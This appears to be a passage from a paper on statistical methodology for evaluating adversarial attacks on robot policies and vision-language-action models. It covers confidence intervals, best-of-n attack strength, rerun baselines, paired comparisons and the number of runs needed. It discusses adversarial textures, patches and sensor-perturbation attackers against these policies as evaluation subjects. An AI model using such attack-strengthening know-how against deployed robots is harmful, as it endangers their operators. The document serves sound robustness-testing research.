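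Jiang and colleagues got a very different result on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot carries out chains of five instructions. In training, the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a certain range, but the official test always puts them in the same places. When the researchers drew new positions from the whole training range, the policy X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 tasks per chain instead of 4.17. Repeating the test from the official positions would have missed this drop. A claim has to match the range of start states that the researcher sampled.

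Neither experiment involved an attack, and the small changes on LIBERO may not hold under one. Those policies succeeded in about 97% of rollouts, so start states could make little difference. They could matter much more for an attacked policy that succeeds half the time. An attack may also work better on the start states used to design it than on others, which is why Xia and colleagues tested their textures on new start states.

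Running more rollouts from each start state does not increase the number of start states sampled. The official version of one block-stacking test in SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, has 24 start states. Jiang and colleagues ran each one 12 times, for 288 rollouts per policy. They note that their confidence intervals treat these as 288 independent outcomes and ignore the repetition. The rollouts measure success on those 24 start states well, but any claim about new start states rests on a sample of only 24.

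### Chance inside a rollout

Many policies make random choices while they run. Gleave and colleagues' victim policies, for example, drew each action from a probability distribution, so the same position could lead to different moves. If the robot will use fresh random numbers in practice, the test should too, because a patch tested with one fixed set of random numbers may work only with that set.

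A researcher can also remove a source of randomness. Andam and colleagues trained policies that sample their actions at random, but the final scores are for versions that always take the same action in the same situation. These scores apply only to the deterministic versions, so a robot that samples its actions needs a separate test.

The last source of variation remains even when every seed is fixed, because two processors can round the same calculation slightly differently. In a simulation, the scene determines the camera image, the image determines the robot's next action, and the action changes the scene. This loop can amplify a difference far too small to see, especially when objects touch.

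Jiang and colleagues followed this process in a LIBERO task involving a bowl. They kept the policy, seed, start state, code and type of graphics card the same, and changed only the computer's main processor. The simulated states differed after the first step, but only in tiny decimals. The difference reached the camera images at step 54 and the robot's actions at step 58. By step 88 it had changed the reward and end-of-task signals. Much of the growth in the difference came from contact between the bowl and the table as the robot grasped and lifted the bowl.

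When the comparison was repeated on ten LIBERO tasks, the simulated states diverged in all ten, and in five the difference reached the images and actions. Reruns on the same machine were identical. On CALVIN, changing the main processor made no difference in any of 50 test sequences, but changing the graphics card altered the actions from the first step. A fixed seed therefore doesn't guarantee an identical rollout on a setup that no one has checked. It may not give one even on a checked setup, since about half of the paired rollouts in the companion study ended differently on a rerun.

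Many studies measure attack success by comparing rollouts from the same start state with and without a patch. If the clean rollouts ran on one machine and the attacked ones on another, some of the differences come from the change of machine rather than the patch. Running both conditions on the same machine avoids that problem.

Jiang and colleagues recommend publishing the outcome of every rollout along with the seeds, start states, hardware and software versions. They say another laboratory's results should agree with the published ones within the uncertainty expected from a finite number of rollouts, but need not reproduce each rollout exactly.

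### What recent papers repeated

The next table compares six papers from 2025 and 2026 on attacks against robot controllers. Three of them used the attacks to test a defence. A cell is one combination of victim, attack and test conditions. The last column gives the uncertainty each paper reports with its main results.

| Paper | Victims | Attack runs | Rollouts per cell | Interval or spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
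| Xia and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | Best of four candidate textures | 30 in the Object-suite control | Interval, with the selected textures held fixed |
| Iranmanesh and Liu | One policy | Stickers with the object's name | 59 that met the clean condition | None; described as an exact count |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* | Four versions of OpenVLA, one per suite, and a second model, Hume | Patches fitted to the opening frames | 1,000 per suite | None with the main success rates |
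| *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* | Three fine-tuned copies of one network | One random start for the ten-step search; five in a separate check | 30 | Standard deviation over the three copies; interval over 21 attack settings |
| Nakanishi and colleagues | Median of eight | About 70 or four, depending on the attack; strongest kept | 20 | Standard deviation over rollouts |
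| Andam and colleagues | Best under attack from a sweep of settings | 2,328 across three types of attack | 1,000 | Standard deviation over rollouts |

Only one of the six papers reports any variation between victims, and that variation comes from the last stage of training. None gives an interval that covers both new victims and new attack runs. Some have good reasons, since a paper about one downloaded policy doesn't need new victims, and stickers that simply name an object involve little or no search to repeat. But "±" may mean different things in different papers, either how much one robot's score varies from rollout to rollout or how much retrained robots differ.

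*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* reports a difference of 2.4 percentage points between two defences, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.9 calculated by resampling the 21 attack settings. This interval shows that the advantage does not depend on one or two of those settings, but not how much it would change if both defences were retrained from scratch.

### The average attack and the strongest one

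Variation between victim policies and variation between attack runs affect a robot's security differently. The owner usually has one trained policy, which could be one of the weak ones. An attacker may be able to search for a patch many times, try the results on a copy of that policy, and use the best, so variation between attack runs helps the attacker.

Let $q(v,a)$ be the true success rate of attack run $a$ against victim $v$. The success rate of the attack method, $\mu$, is the average of $q(v,a)$ over both victims and attack runs. An attacker who keeps the best of $n$ runs instead achieves, on average over victims,

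$$M_n = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{q(v,a_1),\ldots,q(v,a_n)\}\big].$$

With one run, $M_1=\mu$. Further runs can raise $M_n$ but never lower it, because the attacker can always ignore a bad patch.

Suppose that in the kitchen one search in five finds a patch that works 90% of the time, and the rest find patches that work 30% of the time. The average success rate is 42%. The best of five searches averages 70%, since there is a 67% chance that at least one finds a strong patch. The best of 20 averages 89%. If the boundary is at a 50% success rate, this patch size is below it for the average search but well above it for an attacker with five tries. Anyone reporting a boundary for the strongest attack therefore has to state how many tries the attacker gets.

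The average is still the right measure for some purposes. A researcher testing whether a change makes the search more effective should compare averages across runs. The average also describes the expected result for an attacker who has no copy of the policy and cannot try out patches before using one.

Gleave and colleagues trained five opponents against each victim, from five seeds. Their graphs show the median win rate during training, with a band from the lowest seed to the highest, so readers can see what a typical attack run achieves. Their final results use the best of the five over 1,000 games, which shows what an attacker can do with a few attempts.

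### How hard to search

Nakanishi and colleagues searched much more extensively for the strongest attack. Their attacker can change each of the robot's sensor readings by a small amount. Two of their attack methods, SA-RL and PA-AD, train a neural network to find the most damaging changes. They made about seventy training runs with the PPO algorithm, varying the seeds and settings, and four runs per method with the SAC algorithm, varying only the seed. They tested each attacker and kept the victim's worst score. They used the same number of attack runs for every defence they compared.

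The experiments on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, included ten victims trained in different ways. Only two had their lowest score under an attack from the larger search. For six others, the most damaging attack was one of those with only four training runs, and for the remaining two it was a simpler attack that needs no training and calculates each change from the victim's own networks. Trying one kind of attack seventy times can therefore miss a weakness that a different kind finds in four tries.

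Andam and colleagues trained even more attackers, 2,328 against each reported victim. Of these, 1,296 were PA-AD attackers, 600 were SA-RL and 432 were Robust Sarsa, which learns how much reward the victim can expect and uses this estimate to choose its changes. They cite earlier evaluations that used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. Each of their attackers had 1,000 rollouts, and a full set took about 1,382 hours on one processor core for one victim on one robot. The total for eight training methods and three robots was about 33,000 hours, not counting the training of the victims or the attacks used to select them.

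The 2,328 attackers differ in their settings because these attacks are sensitive to choices such as the learning rate. Varying the settings is a sensible way to look for the strongest attacker, but it is less useful for estimating how much an attack varies by chance, which requires several runs with the same settings.

Andam and colleagues averaged their rollouts using the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This makes the result less sensitive to a few extreme rollouts. But an attack that topples the robot in one rollout out of five might leave this average almost unchanged, because all the falls would be in the discarded lowest quarter. Somebody concerned about safety would also want to know the share of rollouts that end in a fall.

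Researchers comparing two defences have to use the same number of attackers for each. If one defence faced 50 attack runs and the other 2,000, the second would tend to have a lower worst score even if the two were equally good. This makes worst scores hard to compare across papers. Nakanishi and colleagues and Andam and colleagues both tested a defence called WocaR on HalfCheetah, with the same limit on the attacker's changes and the same two million training steps. Nakanishi and colleagues reported a lowest score of 1,566, while Andam and colleagues reported −89 for the basic version and 4,397 for a version with an added penalty. The two papers used different victims, selected them differently and ran different numbers of attackers, so any of these could explain the difference in scores.

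### Testing the winner again

The best score rises with the number of tries partly because a longer search is more likely to find an attack that really is better. The rest of the rise comes from luck in the tests, as with the best of Xia and colleagues' four textures.

Luck alone can make the best of several patches look much more effective than it is. If 20 patches all have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested in 20 rollouts, the highest observed rate will be about 71% on average. Retesting that patch on fresh rollouts would give 50% on average. If a patch really is better than the others, the retest removes the effect of luck but keeps the real advantage.

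Nakanishi and colleagues do not describe such a retest, and they gave each attacker only 20 rollouts. Even with equal numbers of attackers, the effect would be larger for defences whose scores vary more between rollouts. On HalfCheetah, one version of VALT scored 4,868 under the strongest PPO-trained PA-AD attacker, with a standard deviation of 87 between rollouts. A rival defence, PA-ATLA, scored 4,063 with a standard deviation of 941. If 70 equally strong attackers each produced this much variation, the lowest of their 20-rollout averages would fall about 50 points below the true average for VALT and about 500 points below it for PA-ATLA.

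The gap between these two defences is about 800 points. Luck of this size could account for more than half of that gap, but it would not reverse their order. Andam and colleagues tested each attacker with 1,000 rollouts. If the rollouts had a standard deviation of 941, an ordinary average over 1,000 of them would have a standard error of only 30. Even among 1,296 equally strong attackers, the lowest average would be only about 100 points too low.

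Selecting the victim can bias results in the opposite direction, making the policy look more robust than it is. Andam and colleagues ran the full set of attacks on several candidate policies and reported the one that held up best. Some of its advantage may have come from lucky rollouts, or from attackers that happened to suit the other candidates better. Training a new set of attackers against the chosen victim would show how much of its robustness remains. This takes more computation than retesting a patch because luck also affects the attackers' training, which has to be repeated.

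### Restarts and attackers from other seeds

Restarting an attack as a check takes less computation than training thousands of attackers. Some attacks search for a harmful change by taking small steps from a random starting point, and the result can depend on where the search begins. One of the attacks in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* works this way, with ten steps and one starting point. In a separate check, the paper reports the lowest success rate from five starting points. The three policies' success rates were 3 to 8 percentage points lower than with one start, and their ranking stayed the same. With the attacker's changes limited to 0.20, the undefended policy still succeeded 72.5% of the time.

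According to the paper's introduction, however, a different attack with the same limit, taking one large step instead of ten small ones, reduced that policy's success to 2.5%. Restarting the weaker attack made it slightly more effective but still left it far from the worst case. A restart check can show whether a search depends on its starting point, but it can't show that the search is strong.

Another check that takes little compute is to reuse existing attackers. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots together with an adversary, a second network that disturbs the robot's movements. A robot that learns to cope with the adversary is meant to cope with other disturbances too. They repeated the training with different seeds, then tested each robot against the adversaries from the other runs, with 20 trials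 per pairing.

Each robot did well against the adversary it had trained with, and researchers would normally report that score at the end of training. But the robots did very badly against adversaries from other seeds. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to walk east while the wind blows from the north. It learns to lean into that wind, so a wind from the south knocks it over. Training with another seed might have produced a south wind instead.

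Robots trained with three adversaries at once did well after the swap, but Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that those adversaries could simply have been weaker. They therefore also tested the robots with altered friction and body weight, using ten training seeds. The extra adversaries clearly helped on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the average score on the held-out tests was 913 after training with one adversary and 1,598 with three. On Ant the scores were 3,206 and 3,272, which is little evidence of a benefit.

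Testing each robot against the adversaries from the other training runs requires no further training, and ten runs give 90 new pairings. If a robot fails in any of them, that is good evidence that it is vulnerable. Success in all of them is weaker evidence that it is robust, because those adversaries learned to disturb other robots, and a new one trained against this robot might disturb it more effectively.

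Gleave and colleagues trained one of their victims further against the opponent that had beaten it, and the victim learned to resist that opponent. Running the attack again on the retrained victim produced a new opponent that won in a different way, by getting physically in the victim's path. A test with only the original opponent would have suggested that the defence worked.

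## How should a confidence interval for attack success be computed?

A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that, over many repeats of an experiment, would capture the true value 95% of the time. The variation it covers depends on what changes between repeats. If a repeat means new rollouts with the same patch and the same victim, the interval covers only chance variation between rollouts. To cover new attack runs or new victims, researchers have to test several of them and calculate the interval from the differences between them.

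### One attack on one policy

Suppose a fixed patch succeeds in $x$ of $n$ independent rollouts against a fixed victim, so the observed rate is $\hat p = x/n$. The simplest interval, known as the Wald interval, is

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The square root is the standard error, estimated from the observed rate. If the attack succeeds in every rollout or in none, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is zero and the interval has no width. With 18 successes in 18 rollouts, it runs from 100% to 100%. But an attack with a true success rate of 95% has about a 40% chance of succeeding in all 18 rollouts, so the nominal 95% interval would miss the true rate about that often.

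The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate true rate $q$ instead of from the observed one. It contains every $q$ for which $|\hat p - q| \le z\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. Solving for $q$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It contains every $q$ for which the chance of $x$ or more successes and the chance of $x$ or fewer are both at least 2.5%. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, so it is usually wider than the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average but somewhat lower for some true rates.

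The table applies all three to two results from DMT-Attack, Xia and colleagues' search for disruptive tablecloth textures. Each count is the number of failures among the start states from which the clean policy had succeeded.

| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 29 (π0.5, Goal suite) | 6% to 35% | 10% to 38% | 8% to 40% |
| 18 of 18 (OpenVLA-OFT, Object suite) | 100% to 100% | 82% to 100% | 81% to 100% |

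The Wilson interval is a sensible default, but Clopper–Pearson is better when a reader needs guaranteed coverage, for example for a safety limit. With either method, the interval when every attack fails is the mirror image of the interval when every attack succeeds.

All three methods assume independent rollouts. The 29 rollouts in the first row came from ten tasks with up to three start states each. If the texture disrupts some tasks but not others, start states from the same task will tend to give the same result. The 29 rollouts would then provide less information about new tasks than 29 independent ones, and the intervals would be too narrow.

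### The DMT-Attack interval

Xia and colleagues tested two policies on four LIBERO suites, giving eight cells. In each cell, they ran 30 new rollouts with the best of four candidate textures. The clean policy had succeeded from 202 of the 240 test start states. Clean-conditioned ASR averaged 57.9% across the cells and ranged from 20.7% to 100%.

For the interval around this average, Xia and colleagues added up the binomial variances of the eight cells:

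$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{64}\left[\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n_1} + \cdots + \frac{r_8(1-r_8)}{n_8}\right],$$

where $r_j$ is the clean-conditioned ASR in cell $j$ and $n_j$ is the number of clean successes there. The standard error is about 3.1 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.0 points on either side, or 51.9% to 63.9%.

This is a Wald interval, so the cell with 18 successes out of 18 adds no variance. If that cell's true rate were 91%, the middle of its Wilson interval, the average's margin of error would grow only from 6.0 to 6.2 percentage points.

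Leaving variation between searches out of the interval could matter much more. Xia and colleagues point out that the interval holds the selected textures fixed. Each cell has only one texture, so the main experiment can't show how much a second search would change the result. If, for illustration, results from repeated searches in the same cell had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, independently across cells, the margin would double to 12 points, giving an interval of about 46% to 70%.

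The published interval describes these eight textures. To get an interval for DMT-Attack as a method, the researchers would have to run the whole search several times in each cell.

### A second clean run as the baseline

An attack that does nothing can have a clean-conditioned ASR well above zero, because a policy that samples its actions might succeed once and fail the next time.

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, measured how often this happens. They studied a small network meant to help a robot arm, rather than attack it, by taking over for 40 steps when the arm seems stuck. They tested it with the policy π0.5 on four simulated tasks, using 324 scenes per task and three repeats of each. As a placebo, they also ran the uncorrected policy a second time from the same scenes.

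| Task | Clean success | Clean successes that failed on a plain rerun | Clean successes that failed with the corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 54.0% | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Rotate a QR code | 60.8% | 27.9% | 25.2% |
| Place an object to the left of another | 38.3% | 33.6% | 30.4% |
| Place an object to the right of another | 34.0% | 41.8% | 44.2% |

An attack that did nothing would therefore have a clean-conditioned ASR between 28% and 42% on these tasks. Accounting for this baseline can reverse a conclusion. On the hammer task, a plain rerun failed in 36.8% of the cases where the robot had succeeded without the corrector, while a run with the corrector failed in 29.1% of them. The 29.1% alone would suggest that the corrector did harm, but its failure rate was 7.6 percentage points lower than the plain rerun's, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 12.9.

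The size of this baseline depends on how reliable the policy is from each start state. If the clean policy succeeds from start state $i$ with probability $s_i$, and reruns are independent, the expected baseline is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s_i(1-s_i)]}{\mathbb{E}[s_i]} \le 1 - \mathbb{E}[s_i].$$

The two sides are equal when all start states are equally hard. On the hammer task, the limit is 46%, and the measured 36.8% is lower because the policy is more reliable from some start states than from others.

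The inequality is useful for papers that report only one clean run. In DMT-Attack, the clean policies succeeded in 84.2% of rollouts on average, so plain reruns should account for at most about 16 of the 57.9 points. For the OpenVLA-OFT cell on the Object suite, where clean success was 60%, the limit is 40%. These limits are estimates, since 30 rollouts are too few to measure a clean success rate precisely.

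A second clean run measures the baseline directly. Let $C_i$ and $C'_i$ be 1 if the robot succeeds from start state $i$ in the first and second clean runs, and $A_i$ be 1 if it succeeds under attack. The attack's effect beyond the baseline is

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i\,(C'_i - A_i)}{\sum_i C_i}.$$

The first clean run only selects the start states. The second clean run and the attacked run can then be compared fairly, because neither influenced the selection. A harmless texture or patch is still needed as a separate control.

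The plain drop in success rate does not need a second clean run, because in a rerun with no attack, the successes that turn into failures are balanced on average by failures that turn into successes. Clean-conditioned ASR counts only the successes that turn into failures.

Researchers could also try to remove the problem by fixing the policy's random numbers. When Sheng and colleagues did this, three repeats of 100 scenes agreed every time, so all the disagreement had come from the policy's own sampling. The baseline would then be zero for an exact rerun, but it might not be for an attacked rollout, because any visible patch changes the camera image and can send the robot down a different path, even if the patch is harmless on average. Sheng and colleagues left the sampling random in their main experiment because a deployed policy would also be random.

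The clean and attacked rollouts should also run in the same session. Over eleven launches of identical code on the same 324 hammer rollouts, Sheng and colleagues saw clean success range over 14.5 points. Binomial chance would explain about 9 of those points, or somewhat more because each scene appeared three times, and they found no cause for the rest. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that success rates still fluctuated by 2 to 3 points across ten repeats of the same experiment on the same scenes.

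On physical robots the shift can be much larger. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After the laboratory was reorganised, it succeeded in none of 8 attempts from the same start states. They recommend alternating between the conditions being compared within one session, without telling the evaluator which is which.

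### Several attack runs or victims

When an experiment has $k$ independent runs, each with its own victim and its own attack, the simplest valid approach treats each run's success rate as one data point. If the rates have mean $\bar p$ and standard deviation $s$, the t interval is

$$\bar p \pm t_{k-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The multiplier $t_{k-1}$ replaces 1.96 because a standard deviation estimated from a few runs is uncertain. It is 2.26 for ten runs, 2.78 for five, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two. The formula needs no separate term for random variation within runs, because that variation already adds to the spread of the observed rates.

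The confidence interval for Sahu and Pandey's five retrained computer-use agents, whose success rates ranged from 0% to 86%, depends heavily on whether the unit is the agent or the individual outcome. A t interval on the five rates runs from 5% to 102%, while pooling all 105 outcomes gives 44% to 63%. The impossible upper limit of 102% shows that the normal approximation behind the t formula fits these scattered rates badly. Still, the interval's width fairly reflects how uncertain the average remains after only five such runs.

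The bootstrap replaces the normal approximation with repeated resampling of the data. A researcher draws five runs at random from the original five, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. Within each drawn run, the researcher resamples the rollouts in the same way, then averages the results across all the drawn runs. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

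Resampling has to start with the runs, because resampling the 105 outcomes from a single pool would reproduce the narrow pooled interval. For Sahu and Pandey's data, resampling only the runs gives an interval of about 21% to 82%, and also resampling the rollouts within each run widens it slightly.

Sheng and colleagues used a bootstrap of this kind, resampling the 324 scenes and keeping the three repeats of each scene together. For the hammer task, the net gain was 13.5 points, with an interval from 9.4 to 17.7. They also reported p-values from a standard test but gave them less weight, because that test treats the three repeats as independent. Their interval reflects variation in scenes and in the policy's sampling, with the weights of the policy and the corrector held fixed.

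The same reasoning applies when a simulation is never reset. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated industrial tasks from the company Holiday Robotics, has robots perform one job after another, each starting from whatever state the last one left. Jobs within a run therefore depend on one another, so the paper uses the run as the unit of analysis. An attack that knocks over a part early in a run could cause the next twenty jobs to fail, but those failures would count as one observation.

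The Wilson interval also works on runs if each run has a yes-or-no outcome. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) used language models to design training programs for simulated robots and made ten complete runs per task. On the humanoid walking task, four of the ten runs produced a working policy, which gives a Wilson interval of 17% to 69%. A researcher could treat attack runs the same way, for example by counting a run as a success if its patch works in more than half of a large number of rollouts. The interval would then estimate how often a search produces a strong patch.

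### Too few runs

Both methods are unreliable with few runs, especially if the results fall into separate groups. If 60% of Sahu and Pandey's training runs really end near a success rate of 80% and the rest near 9%, three runs have a 28% chance of all landing in the same group. The t interval would then usually be narrow and miss the true average, because the three success rates would be close together. With five runs the chance is still 9%, so the interval can't be relied on to contain the true average 95% of the time.

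Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow even without separate groups. With three runs, one resample in nine is the same run drawn three times. The resampled averages also vary less than they should, because the bootstrap treats the few observed runs as the whole population. For roughly normal data with three runs, the bootstrap interval is about 37% as wide as the t interval, and with five runs it is 63% as wide. *HolidayFactory 1.0* gives a similar warning about related methods that adjust for dependence within runs.

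With three to five runs, a paper should report every run's success rate next to the t interval, because the average and interval alone don't show whether the results cluster.

### Every attack against every victim

The t interval above assumes that each run has its own victim and its own attack. Researchers can also cross them by testing every patch against every victim. Five patches and five victims make 25 pairings, but these are not independent, because a weak victim raises the success rate of all five patches and a strong patch does well against all five victims.

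Let $\sigma_V^2$ be the variance between victims, $\sigma_A^2$ the variance between attacks, and $\sigma_{VA}^2$ the extra variation specific to each pairing. With $V$ victims, $A$ attacks and many rollouts per pairing, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{A} + \frac{\sigma_{VA}^2}{VA}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation of attack success is 20 points between victims, 10 between attacks and 10 for particular pairings. With five victims and five attacks, the standard error is 10.2 points. Treating the 25 pairings as independent would give 4.9. Adding more attacks would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from having only five victims.

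A bootstrap for this design resamples the victims and the attacks separately, then uses the results for every pairing of the sampled victims and attacks. It needs a reasonable number of both. In Vinitsky and colleagues' test of ten robots against one another's adversaries, each training run produced one robot and one adversary. The 90 pairings of a robot with another run's adversary therefore come from ten training runs, so a bootstrap should resample the runs.

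Crossing patches with victims also changes what the average success rate measures if each patch was optimised against one of the victims. A patch's success against that victim measures a direct attack, and its success against the other four measures how well the attack transfers. Averaging all 25 pairings would mix the two.

### Comparing two attacks

To compare two attacks on the same policy, researchers should test both from the same start states. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that two shirt-folding policies always succeeded from three of five start states and mostly failed from another. Testing one attack mainly from easy start states and the other mainly from hard ones could make equally effective attacks appear to differ.

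With shared start states, only those where the two attacks give different results affect the comparison. If attack A alone succeeds from $b$ of $n$ start states and attack B alone from $c$, the difference in success rate is $(b-c)/n$, with an approximate 95% interval of

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

McNemar's test gives the matching p-value by checking whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than the numbers of heads and tails would in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. In both rows of this invented example, attack A succeeds from 60 of 100 start states and attack B from 50.

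| Both succeed | Only A | Only B | Neither | Interval for the difference | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 1.5 to 18.5 points | 0.04 |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | −3.7 to 23.7 points | 0.20 |

The success rates are the same in every row, but the difference between the attacks is significant at the 5% level only in the top row. In that row, the attacks mostly succeed from the same start states, so pairing removes much of the chance variation. If a paper reports only 60% and 50%, readers can't tell which case applies.

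If the start states differ, the paired formula does not apply and the sample sizes are essential. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compare two pancake-flipping policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 attempts. The Newcombe interval for the difference, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates, is −10 to 44 percentage points. With ten times as many attempts and the same success rates, it would be 9 to 27 points. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of attempts along with the percentages.

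A paired interval for one patch against another doesn't measure how results would vary across new searches. Comparing attack methods requires pairing runs of each method. In DMT-Attack, the strongest rival on average was UPA-RFAS, an earlier patch attack, which scored 44.7%. The new attack did better in all eight cells, by 3.7 to 20.7 points. Treating the eight differences as data points gives an average advantage of 13.2 points and a t interval from 8.8 to 17.6.

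If the textures and patches in each cell came from separate searches, this interval includes the random variation between searches, unlike the published interval for DMT-Attack alone. The eight cells use only two policies, with one copy of each, so the result does not extend to retrained copies of those policies or to other kinds of policy.

### How many LIBERO records are significant?

Jiang and colleagues examined what published success rates can prove without the results of individual rollouts. They looked at papers claiming a higher success rate on a robot benchmark than the previous best policy. Those rates measure performance without an attack, but comparisons between attacks on LIBERO often rely on the same kind of percentages.

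Their test is a version of the paired comparison above that treats each task separately. For two reported success rates, they worked out the most and least favourable ways the individual results could line up. If even the least favourable arrangement gives a significant difference at the 5% level, they call the gain provably significant. If even the most favourable one doesn't, the gain cannot be significant. Otherwise, the published percentages aren't enough to determine whether the gain is significant, as in the invented example.

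A LIBERO suite has ten tasks, usually with 50 rollouts each. Suppose the previous record is 97%, or 485 successes in 500 rollouts. By these formulas, a gain of one or two successes is never significant, and a gain of eight or more always is. Whether a gain of three to seven successes (0.6 to 1.4 percentage points) is significant depends on which rollouts succeeded.

On LIBERO, only 19.8% of the claimed records were provably significant. The share was 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on the household benchmark RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. Fewer papers report results on the last two benchmarks, so successive records are further apart and the differences are easier to prove. The higher shares therefore do not necessarily reflect more careful research.

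The other 80% of LIBERO records may still reflect real improvements. Some of the gains are too small to be significant under any arrangement of the individual results, but others are undecided and could prove significant if those results were known. Even a gain that fails the test may be real, because a test on 500 rollouts can miss a small improvement. The audit shows that readers can't verify most of these records from the published percentages. They would need the outcome of every rollout to run the paired test.

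Provable significance also has limits, because the test treats both policies as fixed and covers only variation between rollouts, not variation from retraining. It also assumes that nobody used the test results to choose the policy. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of such a choice on a small model of their own, which they saved at several points during training. Reporting the best-scoring copy for each LIBERO suite raised the model's average from 95.1% to 97.6%. This 2.5-point gain came entirely from choosing copies by test score, and it is larger than the 1.6 points that would make a record provably significant in the example above.

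## How many runs are enough?

The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary from run to run and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. A handful of runs is enough to detect a large difference when an attack succeeds at nearly the same rate in every run, but dozens may be too few to detect a moderate difference when the rates vary widely.

### From power to a number of runs

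Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two methods of searching for a patch in the kitchen experiment have different average success rates. Each method gets $n$ runs, each with a new victim and a new patch. The power of the experiment is the chance that it detects a true difference of size $\Delta$. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance, called $\alpha$, of reporting a difference when there is none.

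If the success rates of both methods have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test announces a difference when the observed one exceeds $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another $z_\beta = 0.84$ standard errors above it. Therefore

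$$\Delta = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{2\sigma^2(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With these values, $n$ is about $15.7\,(\sigma/\Delta)^2$. If $\sigma = 0.05$, detecting a difference of 0.05 (5 percentage points) takes about 16 runs per method. If $\sigma = 0.3$, detecting a difference of 0.18 takes about 44. The second difference is more than three times as large, but detecting it takes nearly three times as many runs because $\sigma$ is six times as large. With $\sigma = 0.3$, detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 565 runs per method.

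The formula treats $\sigma$ as known. A t-test estimates it from the data, so it needs about one more run per method in the first two examples. This adjustment matters more when there are only a few runs. The table gives the smallest difference that a t-test detects with 80% power.

| Runs per method | Detectable difference if σ is 5 points | Detectable difference if σ is 30 points |
|---|---|---|
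| 3 | 15 points | 92 points |
| 5 | 10 points | 61 points |
| 10 | 7 points | 40 points |
| 20 | 5 points | 27 points |
| 45 | 3 points | 18 points |

No fixed number of runs, such as three or five, suits every experiment, because the number needed depends on the square of $\sigma/\Delta$, and $\sigma$ varies widely between experiments. Retrained robot policies on LIBERO-Plus had standard deviations below half a point without an attack, while Sahu and Pandey's retrained agents had one of more than 30 points. With three runs and a $\sigma$ of 30 points, the required difference of 92 points is impossible, because one average would have to be near 0% and the other near 100%, where success rates can't have a standard deviation that large.

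To estimate a single average with a 95% interval of $\pm h$, a researcher needs about $(1.96\,\sigma/h)^2$ runs. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $h = 0.1$ (10 percentage points), that is about 35 runs.

### Estimating the variation first

Nobody knows $\sigma$ before the experiment. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) applied power analysis to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error. Its procedure estimates $\sigma$ from a small pilot experiment, then uses the estimate to choose the number of runs.

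"How Many Random Seeds?" compares two versions of a training algorithm on HalfCheetah, one that adds noise to the robot's actions and one that adds it to the network's weights. In a pilot with five runs each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. A t-test gave p = 0.1. A power calculation showed that five runs each would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time, and that ten would miss it 19% of the time. With ten runs each, the test gave p = 0.0037.

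Colas and colleagues also took $\Delta$ from the pilot, which is risky. If the pilot overestimates the difference, the main experiment will be too small to detect the real one. It is safer to set $\Delta$ to the smallest difference that would change the conclusion and use the pilot only to estimate $\sigma$.

The pilot's estimate of $\sigma$ can also be far off. With five pilot runs of roughly normal data, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 2.9 times the estimate, and the experiment would then need eight times as many runs as the estimate implies. Even with 20 pilot runs, it could need about twice as many as the estimate implies. Colas and colleagues give an example in which an experiment needs 17 runs, but the researcher chooses seven because a pilot of five underestimates the standard deviation by 40%. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment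 than the formula prescribes.

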